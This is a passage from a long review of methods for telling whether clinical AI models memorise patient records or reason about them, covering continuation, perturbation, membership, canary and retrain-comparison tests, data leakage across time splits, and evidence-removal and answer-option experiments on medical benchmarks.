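| 50 codes | 0.742 (23) | 0.751 (162) | 0.724 (202) |

Even with 50 codes, the model flagged only 2% of patients with a sensitive infectious disease, 8% of those with substance abuse and 11% of those with a sensitive mental health condition. When it flagged someone for a mental health condition, it was right 72% of the time.

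### Why a longer prompt may simply allow better inference

The rise in AUROC with prompt length could occur without memorisation, even though it looks like the model recalling a patient's record. A doctor who had never met the patient would also make better predictions from 50 codes than from age alone. Suppose 5% of patients have a certain infection, and a particular laboratory result appears in 40% of them and in 2% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, 20 with the infection and 19 without it would have that result, so a model that has memorised nobody should put the risk at 51% (20 of 39) given that result, well above the 30% cut-off.

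Tonekaboni and colleagues accept this explanation for the patient whose very low CD8 count led the model to predict HIV. They are more worried about a 48-year-old with a history of falls who came to the emergency department and soon went home. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations, although they saw nothing in the prompt to suggest it. But repeated falls can be a sign of heavy drinking, and 31% is barely over the cut-off, so this case is not clear evidence of memorisation either.

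A better check would give the model equally long prompts from patients left out of its training. If its predictions improved just as much for these patients, the extra codes would be supplying medical information rather than triggering memory. The study does not report this comparison for the sensitive diagnoses.

The perturbation test changes a personal detail and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. If a model predicts hepatitis C for a patient aged 52 but not for an otherwise identical patient aged 51 or 53, it has probably memorised that patient's record. In the team's examples, predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, while the predicted risk of alcohol abuse fell for much older patients, as one would expect if the model had learned a general pattern.

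The team checked the method on an artificial model with a planted rule, which made it generate a rare digit whenever a sequence began with 0 and 1. Changing the first digit cut the share of outputs containing the rare digit from 100% to about 2.5%. Changing a real patient's age may not have the same effect. If the other codes in the prompt already single someone out, a model could produce that person's memorised details at any age, and the test would miss the memorisation.

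### Looking inside the model and at rare patients

Two of the tests use information that is not in the codes the model generates. In the probing test, the team trained a classifier to predict sensitive diagnoses from the model's embedding, the list of numbers it uses to summarise a patient. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57, even when the classifier was trained on some of the model's own training patients.

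This near-chance result may partly reflect a weak classifier. With the same 50 codes, the model's generated records predicted the diagnoses with an AUROC above 0.72, so the model must have contained useful information. The probing test did work on the artificial model, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, but a trace of one patient would be much harder to find than the planted signal, which had one of the embedding's numbers reserved for it.

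The membership test checks whether the model assigns higher probabilities to its training records than to other records. The team averaged the log probabilities of the least likely codes in each record, using up to 1,024 codes per patient. Training patients scored slightly higher than test patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The subgroup test covers people who might be easier to identify. The team prompted the model with a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data. Two prompts led to worrying predictions, but their rare codes, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, already reveal substance abuse and a mental health condition, so the predictions required little or no memorisation. The sensitivity test flagged no patients aged 85 or over, who make up about 5% of the dataset.

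### Renaming the possible answers

Another way to test for memory is to reword a task without changing its meaning. Li, Dhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *MetaHarmonizer*, where the task was to match column names from cancer studies to 736 standard names in a public data dictionary. Five language models matched 83.0% to 89.7% of the 165 test columns correctly. The team's own program, which compares names by spelling and meaning, scored 10 to 24 points lower.

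The team then replaced all 736 standard names with new names of the same meaning. The language models lost 12.1 to 23.6 points, while the program's accuracy changed by −1.8 to +3.0 points. The program now led every language model by 2.4 to 7.3 points. It served as a reference model, and its stable score suggests that the new names were not much harder to match. The language models' original lead therefore seems to have depended on knowing the published names. They still coped better than the program when the team reworded the column names from the studies.

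The models' answers to direct questions supported this explanation. Without seeing the dictionary, three of the five models could produce 80% to 100% of the standard names the team asked for. When the team asked them to continue the list in its original order, one model got 7% right and the others got none right. They had learned which name belonged to which medical concept without memorising the list as a sequence. A continuation test alone would have missed nearly all of this knowledge.

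The same control could work for hospital data if a tester replaced MIMIC's measurement labels with equivalent terms. But a fall in score would not show that the model had memorised patient records, because it could have learned the labels from public code.

### What a negative probe leaves open

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reports that the MELD test found no evidence that GPT-4 had memorised the medical exam questions examined, but adds that such a test cannot guarantee that the model had never seen them.

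One reason is that a model can remember an answer without remembering the wording. Li, Qian and colleagues tested this by deleting one answer option from exam questions used in training and asking models to supply it. Med-Llama-3, which had been trained on the questions, gave the exact option 15.0% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the general Llama 3. Their rates of 30-token matches differed much less, at 4.2% and 3.1%. A model could remember Ruth's diagnosis but be unable to reproduce a line of her notes.

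A small sample can also miss memorised text. If a model matches none of 200 reports, it could still match up to about 1.5% of all such reports (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). If it saw a tenth of the hospital's reports in training and can reproduce one in 20 of those, it would match 0.5% of all reports, and a test of 200 would find no match 37% of the time.

A developer may have trained a commercial model in ways that make it tend to paraphrase or decline to continue medical records. Such a model could score zero even on text it has memorised. Testers should therefore count refusals separately and try several prompts.

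Testers should also run the same test on a model known to have trained on the records. Me-LLaMA is a natural choice for MIMIC notes. If a tester's prompts produced no matches from Me-LLaMA, a lack of matches from a commercial model would be very weak evidence that it had not trained on the notes. Success with Me-LLaMA would show that the prompts can work, but not that they would work on a model that trained on the notes only once among trillions of other words. Developers can measure sensitivity more exactly by planting made-up records, called canaries, in the training data.

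## What changes when a model is trained with and without the same patient?

Researchers who train a model choose which patients it learns from, so they can apply the counterfactual definition of memorisation directly by comparing models trained with and without a patient's records.

Two teams have run controlled experiments on records from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. Knolle and colleagues studied memorisation bias by training hundreds of models with and without each patient. Stibbe and colleagues trained on one group of patients, held out another, and planted random labels in the records.

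### Two hundred models and a returning patient

Knolle and colleagues asked whether a patient's old records affect a model's predictions when the patient comes back. They used emergency visits, heart tracings and chest X-rays from the Boston hospital, and 10.5 million heart tracings from Massachusetts General Hospital.

The team split each returning patient's records at a point in time. The earlier records could go into training, while the later ones were only for testing. The team then trained 200 models, giving each one the earlier records of a random half of the patients, so that 100 models trained on any given patient's earlier records and 100 did not.

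For each later record, this produces two groups of 100 predictions. The models behind both groups had the same design and were trained on the same mix of other patients, on average, so a consistent difference between the groups must come from training on the patient's own history.

The team compared the groups with an energy test, which measures how far apart two sets of predictions are relative to the spread within each set:

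energy distance = 2 × average gap between the groups − average gap within group 1 − average gap within group 2

Suppose two models trained on a patient's history predict a heart attack risk of 0.2 and 0.3, and two models trained without it predict 0.6 and 0.7. The gaps between the groups average 0.4. The gaps within each group average 0.05, counting the zero gap between each prediction and itself. The energy distance is twice the average gap between groups minus the average gap within each group, or 0.8 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.7. If one group predicted 0.2 and 0.7 and the other predicted 0.3 and 0.6, the energy distance would be only 0.1. For a model that predicts several conditions, the gap between two predictions is the distance between their lists of probabilities.

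Testing tens of thousands of records produces many false alarms, so the team set its threshold to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged records. As a negative control, it divided the 200 models into two groups at random, regardless of which patients they had trained on, so that any differences between the groups would be due to chance. In the emergency data, the test flagged no records with this random split.

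### Equally accurate models can differ in how much they memorise

The emergency models used 64 clinical features to predict hospital admission and critical outcomes. The table shows the share of records for which the patient's history significantly changed the predictions.

| Model | Later records affected | Training records affected | AUROC on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.25% | 93.53% | 0.834 |
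| Logistic regression | 0.04% | 0.77% | 0.825 |
| Neural network | 0.12% | 3.61% | 0.834 |

There were 65,402 later visits, so the effect reached about 1,470 of them with the random forest and about 26 with logistic regression.

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts patients into small groups. The team allowed groups of as few as four visits, so one patient's outcome could make up about a quarter of the predicted risk for a group. Logistic regression has only a few dozen adjustable numbers, or parameters, for 64 features, and they are fitted jointly to hundreds of thousands of visits. The neural network had 3.8 million parameters but memorised much less than the forest, so size alone does not determine how much a model memorises. Size does seem to matter within one type of model. *Memorisation Bias*, an earlier study by Knolle, Menten and colleagues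 (2025), found that many more patients in a set of eye scans were affected when the model grew from 1.5 million to 80 million parameters.

The random forest and the neural network scored almost the same on new patients. A developer who looked only at that score would not notice that a patient's history affected the forest's output in nearly 19 times as many later visits as it affected the network's.

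These percentages show how often the team detected a change, not how large it was. With 100 models in each group, even a slight shift can be statistically significant, so the forest had not necessarily stored the outcomes of 94% of its training visits. The team also split each patient's records so that the later ones would include a newly documented condition, which means the 2.25% doesn't apply to ordinary return visits.

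### Memory that lasts for decades

Training on a patient's heart tracings sometimes changed the model's predictions for tracings made decades later. Few patients have such long follow-up, so it is unclear how common this is. Knolle and colleagues attribute memorisation bias to the similarity between a person's records over time. A model that has linked the shape of one person's heartbeat to a diagnosis may respond to the same shape many years later.

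Their experiment with differential privacy supports this explanation. Differential privacy is a training method that adds random noise to limit what a model can learn from any one unit of data. When the unit was a single tracing, patients' histories still affected many later predictions, and some changed by more than 40 percentage points under the weakest protection. When the unit was a whole patient, the team found at most two affected later tracings at any level of protection. A model can still learn from what a patient's records have in common when each record is protected separately.

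Patient-level protection also made the models less accurate on new patients. Part of that loss came from the team's simple method, which kept only one training record per patient and so discarded about 70% of the tracings in both collections.

### Missed new conditions and inflated scores on old ones

To find out whether memorisation would affect diagnoses, the team turned the predicted probabilities into yes-or-no answers. It then compared sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom a model flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag.

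When patients returned with a condition absent from their earlier records, models trained on those records had lower sensitivity than models trained without them, so they missed more cases. When the patients' health was unchanged, the models trained on their records had higher sensitivity and specificity. In both situations, memorisation shifted the prediction towards the patient's previous state of health.

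The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest. The comparison covered only the later records on which the team had already detected memorisation, so the average effect across all returning patients would be smaller. The result is good evidence that the harm can occur, but it does not show how often it would occur in a working hospital.

Memorising patient records can raise a model's benchmark score while making the model worse at recognising new illness. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 returning patients, 900 have the same conditions as before and 100 have a new one. If memorisation raises accuracy by 3 points in the first group and lowers it by 10 points in the second, overall accuracy rises by 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 points.

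### Splitting by date can leave the same patients on both sides

Researchers often train models on a hospital's older records and test them on its newer ones. *Language Models Are An Effective Patient Representation Learning Technique* (2020) trained on data through 2015 and tested on data from August 2016 to August 2017. It allowed the same patients in both periods because the prediction times did not overlap. *Predicting Inpatient Discharge Prioritization With Electronic Health Records* (2018) also split by date, but removed the test patients from the training data.

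In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, Hendel (2026) measured how much a model's score can rise when the same patients appear in its training and test data. Hendel used hourly intensive care records from two hospital systems, one of them the source of the original MIMIC data, and trained pairs of models to recognise patients who develop sepsis. One model in each pair learned only from patients who were not in the test data. For the other, Hendel replaced some of the training records with different hours from the test patients' stays. Both models had the same amount of training data and were tested on the same records.

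Including the same patients in training raised the AUROC by 1.7 points when the models received only the values measured in each hour, and by 12.0 points when Hendel filled each gap with the patient's last measured value. This common method repeats the same numbers from hour to hour, which makes a patient's records easier to match. A separate classifier that judged whether two records came from the same patient had an AUROC of 0.916 without gap-filling and 0.993 with it.

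Splitting the data by time barely reduced the effect of having the same patients in the training and test sets. When the models were trained on hours early in patients' stays and tested on late ones, sharing patients still added 11.6 points. The outcome in this task was the same for every hour of a stay, so a model that recognised a patient from training could predict the outcome from that alone.

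Hendel got a different result for predictions of whether sepsis would begin within the next 12 hours. When each patient's hours were split randomly between training and test data, having the same patients in both added 15.1 points. When the training data included only a patient's earlier hours, whose outcomes were already known by the time of the test, the gain disappeared (−0.7 points, with a range of −1.4 to +0.1). All the earlier hours were labelled "no sepsis", even for patients who developed it later, so memorising a patient could not reveal that sepsis was coming. This is consistent with the memorisation bias experiments, in which models missed new conditions. However, only 805 of the 1,305 test patients had any earlier hours to include in the training data.

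Splitting records by date is therefore riskier for some outcomes than others. Diabetes or heart failure will usually appear in both a patient's old and new records, so memorising the old diagnosis helps a model predict the new one. But a returning patient must have survived every earlier hospital stay, so memorised records of those stays cannot show that the patient will die in hospital this time, and may lead the model to predict a lower risk of death.

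When a model does better on patients it was trained on, part of the gain could come from test records that are near-copies of training records. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) separated this effect from familiarity with the patient, using recordings of the forces under people's feet as they walked. A neural network predicted the next fraction of a second of each recording. Its error was 0.123 when Subramanian randomly divided short stretches of the recordings between training and test data, 0.139 when the two sets shared no raw signal, and 0.196 when the test patients were new. Near-copies therefore explained less than a quarter of the difference between the first and last errors.

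In another test on 54 people with several recordings, training on a different recording of the same person cut the network's error by 29%, from 0.218 to 0.156. Two other networks improved less. Gait is a stable physical trait, so the effect may be weaker for laboratory results or diagnoses.

Having the same patients in the training and test data does not always raise a score noticeably. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* reports that 18 of 217 test notes came from patients who also had notes in the training data. Removing those 18 notes did not lower the F1 score of any of the nine models. This is weak evidence against memorisation, since even a 20-point gain in accuracy on 18 notes would raise accuracy across all 217 by less than two points.

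### Why these patients are hard to exclude

Within one version of MIMIC-IV, a tester can use the random patient numbers to exclude returning patients, as long as the research team keeps those numbers. *Use of machine learning models to predict mechanical ventilation, ECMO, and mortality* treated each visit as independent and kept no patient identifiers in the final dataset, so one person's visits could appear in both training and test data. The researchers later had to build a new dataset with identifiers to estimate the overlap.

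It is harder to tell whether a patient was in the training data when the test records come from elsewhere in the same health system, because the random numbers in the training data do not match the hospital's own record numbers. Knolle and colleagues point out that neither developers nor hospitals can easily tell which patients contributed to a model. A list linking the random numbers to the record numbers would solve this, but it would also reveal who was in the training data.

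Shifted dates add another difficulty. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) describes using each patient's "anchor year" to rebuild an approximate order of admissions, treating it as the real year. The anchor year in MIMIC-IV is itself shifted, so a tester should use the real three-year period that accompanies it, and exclude shared patients as a separate step.

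### Three tests and their controls

Stibbe and colleagues studied whether a 49.5-million-parameter model that generates medical histories would reveal patients from its training data. They compared the 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients used to train the model with held-out patients. The table shows what each part of the study isolates.

| Part of the study | What it isolates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of later codes | Extra accuracy on training patients, beyond ordinary prediction | 0.6 to 0.7 points |
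| Disclosure of depression | Recall from a prompt that identifies a patient but says little about their health | No excess for training patients |
| Patients without depression (negative control) | How often the model produces the diagnosis wrongly | 11.0% in training patients, 12.0% in held-out patients |
| Random labels, or canaries | Memory alone, because the labels have no medical meaning | AUROC of 0.549 |
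| Random labels of held-out patients (negative control) | Whether the labels can be guessed without memory | AUROC of 0.500 |
| Overfitted model (positive control) | Whether the label test can detect strong memorisation | AUROC of 1.000 |

For the reconstruction test, the team chose 3,000 patients from each group and had the model predict codes 401 to 500 of each history. Accuracy rose for both groups as the prompt included more of the preceding codes. The sensitive-diagnosis test by Tonekaboni and colleagues lacked this comparison between groups. A gap of 0.6 to 0.7 points, or less than one extra correct code per patient, appeared only late in training and with at least 320 codes of context.

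The depression test used 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients, all with the diagnosis. The team prompted the model with the shortest opening stretch of each patient's history that was unique to that patient, and generated 20 continuations. At the point in training where the model predicted held-out histories best, the diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for held-out patients.

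In both groups, the model diagnosed depression about five percentage points less often in patients without the condition than in patients with it. It could therefore infer a little about depression from the prompts, but it did so equally well for patients it had never trained on.

This negative result doesn't rule out a small excess, because the interval for the difference between training and held-out patients ran from −2.6 to +1.6 points. The team also stopped each continuation after 1,000 codes, and about a third of the patients had no depression code among the first 1,000 codes of their history. Some continuations may therefore have ended before the model reached diagnoses it had memorised.

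### What random labels add

For the canary test, the team added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's history and trained a second model on these histories. Medical knowledge and familiarity with the hospital cannot help predict a random label. If the model favours the right label for training patients more often than chance would explain, it must have retained something about those patients.

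The AUROC for training patients rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at the best stage, and stayed near that level to the end. The model's memory of these patients was weak. It assigned a probability above 55% to the correct label for 30,529 training patients and to the wrong label for 22,311, a difference equal to about 3.6% of all training patients. It assigned a probability above 75% to the correct label for only one patient, and to the wrong label for one.

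Weak results like these could also mean that the test was insensitive. To check, the team overfitted a model to 1,000 patients. It gave the correct label a probability above 75% for 979 of them and the wrong label for only two. The test can therefore detect strong memorisation.

The overfitted model was also very confident about most held-out patients, but it was wrong as often as it was right. High confidence alone would have been misleading, so the test needs held-out patients as well as a positive control.

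Recovering a random label doesn't show that the model would disclose a real diagnosis. The random labels were also added to a separate model, not the original, although they had little effect on its other predictions. Its mean AUROC on five hospital tasks was 0.815, compared with 0.817 for the original.

### How the two studies fit together

Knolle and colleagues found detectable effects on nearly all the random forest's training records, while Stibbe and colleagues found only weak memorisation. These results are compatible because the models were very different, and the 200-model design can detect small changes that would rarely alter a diagnosis. Logistic regression and the neural network in the emergency study also showed little memorisation.

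The 200-model design can also identify the memorised patients. With a single model trained on random labels, the team could estimate an excess of about 8,200 patients with the correct label, but could not say which patients the model had memorised, because some get a high score by luck.

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) also trained 200 models per dataset and measured how reliably an outsider could tell from a prediction whether a patient was in the training data. Overall success was close to guessing, but it was almost perfect for a few patients. In the MIMIC-IV emergency records, some patients were easy to detect even from basic details such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed records as in the whole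 dataset.

The canary study needed far fewer training runs. It also tested a model that generates whole histories, so it could look for disclosure of a diagnosis as well as changes in a risk score. But it did not test whether a patient's earlier records affect predictions at a later visit.

### Why outsiders cannot repeat this on a closed model

Outsiders cannot retrain a closed model, and retraining it 200 times would hardly be practical even for its developer. The memorisation bias experiments used much smaller models, and still required 5,200 of them and about 10,000 hours of computing on specialised processors in total.

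Random labels have to be in the data before training starts. A hospital could plant canaries in a future release and look for them in later models, but this wouldn't help test models that may have trained on the existing MIMIC files. The reconstruction and depression tests work on a finished model, but the tester must know which patients were in the training data and which were not. Developers of closed models don't publish that list.

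Results from small hospital models are also a poor guide to how much a large language model would memorise. By its best stage of training, the model trained by Stibbe and colleagues had processed about 300 training sequences per patient. A general model may have been trained on a leaked note only once, which makes memorisation less likely, but its far larger size has the opposite effect. A tester who does not control the training data cannot tell which difference matters more.

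## If the records were new, was the model reasoning?

Even if a model hasn't memorised a patient's records, it can name the right diagnosis without reasoning about the patient. It could copy "endocarditis" from Ruth's notes, rely on her hospital's habit of ordering a certain ultrasound, or respond to wording that resembles many textbook cases.

### A definition that a tester can check

To test for reasoning, we need to define it by behaviour. A model reasons about a case to the extent that its answer changes appropriately when the relevant findings change. Its answer should also stay the same when only irrelevant details change, which *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes as a critical attribute of robust reasoning. If a tester deletes the murmur and the blood cultures from Ruth's record, the model should rate endocarditis as much less likely. Its diagnosis should not change if the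 tester deletes her gout or rewords the notes.

A model's own explanation is a poor substitute for such tests, because a model can write a sound justification for an answer it reached in some other way. When Li and colleagues built EarlyDx, they gave a language model the correct diagnoses and had it write reasoning that led to them. A clinician found 76% of 1,000 such explanations acceptable. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) nonetheless rules out superficial pattern matching because, across 3,033 answers from ten models, the scores for the diagnosis and for the written reasoning rose and fell together.

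### Named and inferred diagnoses

EarlyDx allows a direct check for copying from the input. Li and colleagues took the diagnoses that the information available at admission clearly supported, and separated those named in the model's input from those the model had to infer. A diagnosis counted as named if its full title, or every important word in it, appeared in the input. Named diagnoses made up 43% of the total. The table shows recall, the share of recorded diagnoses that each system found.

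| System | Named diagnoses | Inferred diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| General and medical language models, not trained on EarlyDx | 37–65% | 9–31% (general), 3–6% (medical) |
| Small language model trained on EarlyDx | 74% | 56% |
| Retrieval baseline | 22% | 8% |
| Clinician | 45% | 48% |

The untrained models did much worse when they could not copy the diagnosis. The clinician did about equally well on both groups, although only one clinician was tested.

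The retrieval baseline tests whether coding habits could explain the results. It copies the diagnoses from the most similar visit in the training data, so it can exploit habits such as often billing two conditions together. It found only 8% of the inferred diagnoses, which suggests that such habits explain little of the better general models' performance. However, the medical models scored below even this baseline, and one similar visit is a crude summary of a hospital's habits. The small model learned from 113,814 visits and could have picked up many more of these habits.

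The split also overstates how much the models inferred. If the input contains "CAD" and the recorded diagnosis is "coronary artery disease", the diagnosis counts as inferred, even though the model only had to expand an abbreviation.

The exact percentages are doubtful because they don't fit the study's main results. If GPT-5.5 found 65% of named diagnoses and 31% of inferred ones, its overall recall would be about 46%, but the main results report 77%. The clinician's two figures imply 47%, compared with 68% in the main results. The small trained model's figures imply 64%, which is higher than the 54% reported. The two analyses may have used different visits or scoring. The finding that the untrained models do worse on inferred diagnoses is more believable than the size of the gap.

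### Does the gap count against memorisation?

Li and colleagues base their argument against memorisation on this gap, since memory should help most with diagnoses that are missing from the input.

A small amount of memorisation could still go unnoticed. Suppose a model has memorised the diagnoses for 5% of visits and can infer 27% of the unnamed diagnoses in the others. Its recall on inferred diagnoses would be about 31%, the same as the best general model's. A tester could not tell whether memorisation contributed without knowing how a model of similar ability would score if it had not been trained on the records. A model might also have been trained on a patient's radiology reports but not the separate table of billed diagnoses, in which case memorisation would help it little on this test.

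The team also argues that contamination cannot explain the ranking of the models, because Nemotron, which reproduced no ten-word passages in the continuation test, was not the weakest untrained model. But only three models took that test, and their order by number of matches was the same as their order by F1: GPT-5.5 (0.40), Claude Opus 4.8 (0.28) and Nemotron (0.25). This weakens the team's argument, but it is not evidence of contamination, since three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

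### Removing the evidence

A tester can delete findings from a record to see which ones the model's answer depends on. Li and colleagues removed one type of information at a time from the records of 2,000 visits and rescored a version of their trained model. Without radiology reports, its F1 fell by 0.37 for fractures and by 0.24 for strokes and brain haemorrhages. Without laboratory results, it fell by 0.16 for acute kidney injury. Only removing heart tracings lowered the score for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that doctors diagnose from those tracings.

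A doctor would expect these dependencies. However, a radiology report often states that a bone is broken, so deleting the report also deletes the text that a model could copy. The result for kidney injury is better evidence of inference, because the main clue is a number. Scoring only the inferred diagnoses would make the test more convincing.

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) removed clues step by step from 40 published cases of rare diseases. Clinicians ranked the clues in each case and prepared five versions: the full text, one without the name of the disease, one without the strongest clue, one without the two strongest, and an abstract version without most of the distinctive details. Between the first version and the last, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 32.5% for GPT-4o-mini and from 77.5% to 22.5% for the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1, both older models.

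The team interprets the drop as a sign that some correct diagnoses depended on explicit descriptions rather than robust reasoning. But doctors would also do worse without the decisive clues, and the study did not test any doctors on the shortened cases. Under the definition above, accuracy should fall as the relevant evidence disappears. High accuracy on the most abstract version would be more suspicious, because these cases are public and a model might recognise one from the remaining details.

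Answers that improve when a model is given less information are a clearer sign of unstable reasoning. Ajmal M. and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's answers improved in this way at a rate of 27.5%, probably 11 of the 40 cases. The model's written reasoning was also a poor guide to its answers, since in 68.6% of its failures the reasoning included the correct diagnosis but the final answer did not.

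Removing a detail from a case can weaken a model's preference for a diagnosis without changing its answer. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, from a case. BioMistral changed its diagnosis, while a Qwen model kept its diagnosis but with a much smaller margin over the alternatives. Testers should therefore record a model's probabilities, when it gives them, as well as its answer.

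### Changing the answer options

A tester can change the answer options in an exam question without changing the case. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this new option was correct in 68 of them.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop |
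|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

Bedi and colleagues ran this test in March and April 2025, so the scores are now of historical interest. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to work through a problem before answering, fell the least.

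The altered question is harder than the original, so the drops don't measure pattern matching alone. The model has to be confident enough to reject every specific answer, rather than only pick the best option. Without scores from doctors on the same altered questions, it is unclear how much of the drop this explains.

Newer models still make this mistake. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed the correct option from 100 MedQA questions and explicitly invited the models to abstain. GPT-5.5 chose a wrong option 12% of the time (interval 7% to 20%), and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 6% of the time (3% to 12%).

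The failure rate was much higher in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), where the options for 18 of 70 cases did not include the right diagnosis. When "None of the above" was available, GPT-6 Luna chose it in only 4 of the 18 cases, and GPT-6 Sol never did. Another model, Laya, chose it in 9 of them, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was listed. A tester therefore also needs unaltered cases, because otherwise a model that always rejects the options would get a perfect score.

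The wrong options can also help a model guess the right one. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 37.7% of questions about medical images correctly without seeing the images. Replacing the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions lowered its accuracy to 20%, the rate expected from random guessing.

### Exam scores without the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal (*From Small to Large*, 2026) removed the answer options altogether. Across 2,576 medical exam questions, the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Accuracy fell the most for the two medical models, both versions of MedGemma, by 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points. Part of the fall may again come from the change of task, because a question about the "most likely cause" can have several defensible answers when there is no list to choose from.

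In one test for signs of memorisation, each model was given only the answer options and asked to reconstruct the question. A reconstruction counted if it tested the same knowledge as the original, even in different words. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct, compared with 81.0% of the others. When they had to answer without the options, the gap grew to 14.5 percentage points.

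This result may arise because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct, and the controls support that explanation over memorisation. In a sample of 120 successful reconstructions, 107 could be inferred from the options and standard medical knowledge, and none contained a distinctive detail of the original. When the models had to complete 180 questions given the first half of each, naming the exam collection raised the match with the original text only from 22.3 to 22.4 on a 100-point scale.

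Each developer's larger model also beat its smaller one, by an average of 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 points without them. Familiarity with the questions probably does not explain this lead. The larger models could reconstruct more questions overall, a possible sign of memorisation, but they were less able than usual to reconstruct the questions that they answered correctly and the smaller models did not.

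### Changing what happens to the patient

Replacing a finding can change which diagnosis is correct, while deleting evidence makes a case less certain. *MedEinst* (2026) uses pairs of cases that differ in one decisive item. In one pair, the symptoms are the same, but one version gives the patient a history of a collapsed lung and the other a history of a clot in a deep vein. A model that gives the same diagnosis for both has probably relied on the overall presentation without using the decisive detail.

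Such an edit is useful only if it should change the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a question about dosing heparin, a blood thinner, in which raising the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg changes the correct dose. In another question, changing a man to a woman was realistic but did not change the correct answer.

Models also change their answers for no clinical reason. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), adding text with no new diagnostic information changed the outcome in 8.3% to 31.7% of cases. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often harmless edits, such as paraphrases, change a model's answers, and counting a clinical edit's effect only to the extent that it exceeds that rate.

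Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, selected the hospital records of 2,000 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a language model estimated each patient's risk of needing one within the next day. Zeng and Zhang then changed the latest breathing measurements while keeping the earlier information and the model's previous estimate fixed.

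| Change to the evidence | Average change in estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Slightly, moderately or much worse | +16.4, +30.9 or +45.2 points |
| Slightly, moderately or much better | −11.7, −18.7 or −25.6 points |
| Neutral information | None |
| Repeated information | 0.7 points in either direction |

The model, Qwen3-8B, responded in the right direction at least 97% of the time when the evidence got worse and at least 87% of the time when it improved. It also responded more strongly to stronger evidence. By these measures it met the definition, although moderate and strong signs of recovery had less effect than equally strong signs of decline. The imbalance remained after Zeng and Zhang allowed for the fact that an estimate of 80%, for example, has more room to fall than to rise.

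The model did worse when the evidence stayed the same and only its supposed earlier estimate changed. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26.2 points. A doctor might also give some weight to an earlier assessment, but these earlier estimates were arbitrary, and the model already had a summary of the patient's recent measurements. Telling the model that the earlier estimate might be wrong did not make its predictions more accurate.

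The model's AUROC on the real, unaltered records was only 0.545, even though it responded in the right direction to the artificial changes. Those changes were clear signs of improvement or decline, while real patients' measurements are often ambiguous. The low score also makes it unlikely that the model had memorised many of these patients' outcomes. The controlled edits involved one fairly small model and one hospital, so they do not show how larger models would respond.

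### Running these tests at two hospitals

The simplest addition to a test across health systems is to score named and inferred diagnoses separately. Suppose a model finds 60% of named diagnoses and 20% of inferred ones at both hospitals. If the home records name 60% of diagnoses and the outside records name 30%, the model's overall recall falls from 44% to 32%. This 12-point drop comes entirely from how the hospitals write their notes. A reference model that copies less would have a smaller drop, so the excess drop would not fully correct for this.

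The tester can also score the model on altered versions of the same records at both hospitals. In one version, clinicians would remove the decisive evidence but keep incidental details. For Ruth, they would delete every mention of the murmur and the cultures, any statement of the diagnosis and any later entry that reveals it. They would keep her gout, hernia repair and low sodium. In another, they would keep the evidence and change the incidental details. A third would only reword the record, to measure how often the model's answers change for no clinical reason.

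If the model still answers "endocarditis" without the evidence, it may be recalling Ruth's outcome or responding to the ultrasound order. Deleting the order as well would test the second explanation. If the model gives the right answer only when the incidental details are intact, it is more likely to be relying on memory.

A reference model is still necessary, because the remaining text may make some diagnoses easy to guess. Consider only patients whom a model diagnosed correctly from the full record, and suppose that it still gives the recorded diagnosis after the evidence is gone at these invented rates:

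| | Home | Outside | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Reference model | 27% | 24% | 3 points |
| Excess | | | 12 points |

The excess of 12 points suggests that something specific to the home records helps the tested model answer. It could be memory or a local habit that the editors missed. An excess near zero would not rule out memory, because the edits may have removed the details the model used to recognise a patient.

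The editors should follow the same written rules at both hospitals and should not see the models' answers. If staff at one hospital repeat a finding in several notes, removing only one mention would leave that hospital's cases easier.

### Experts recognise patterns too

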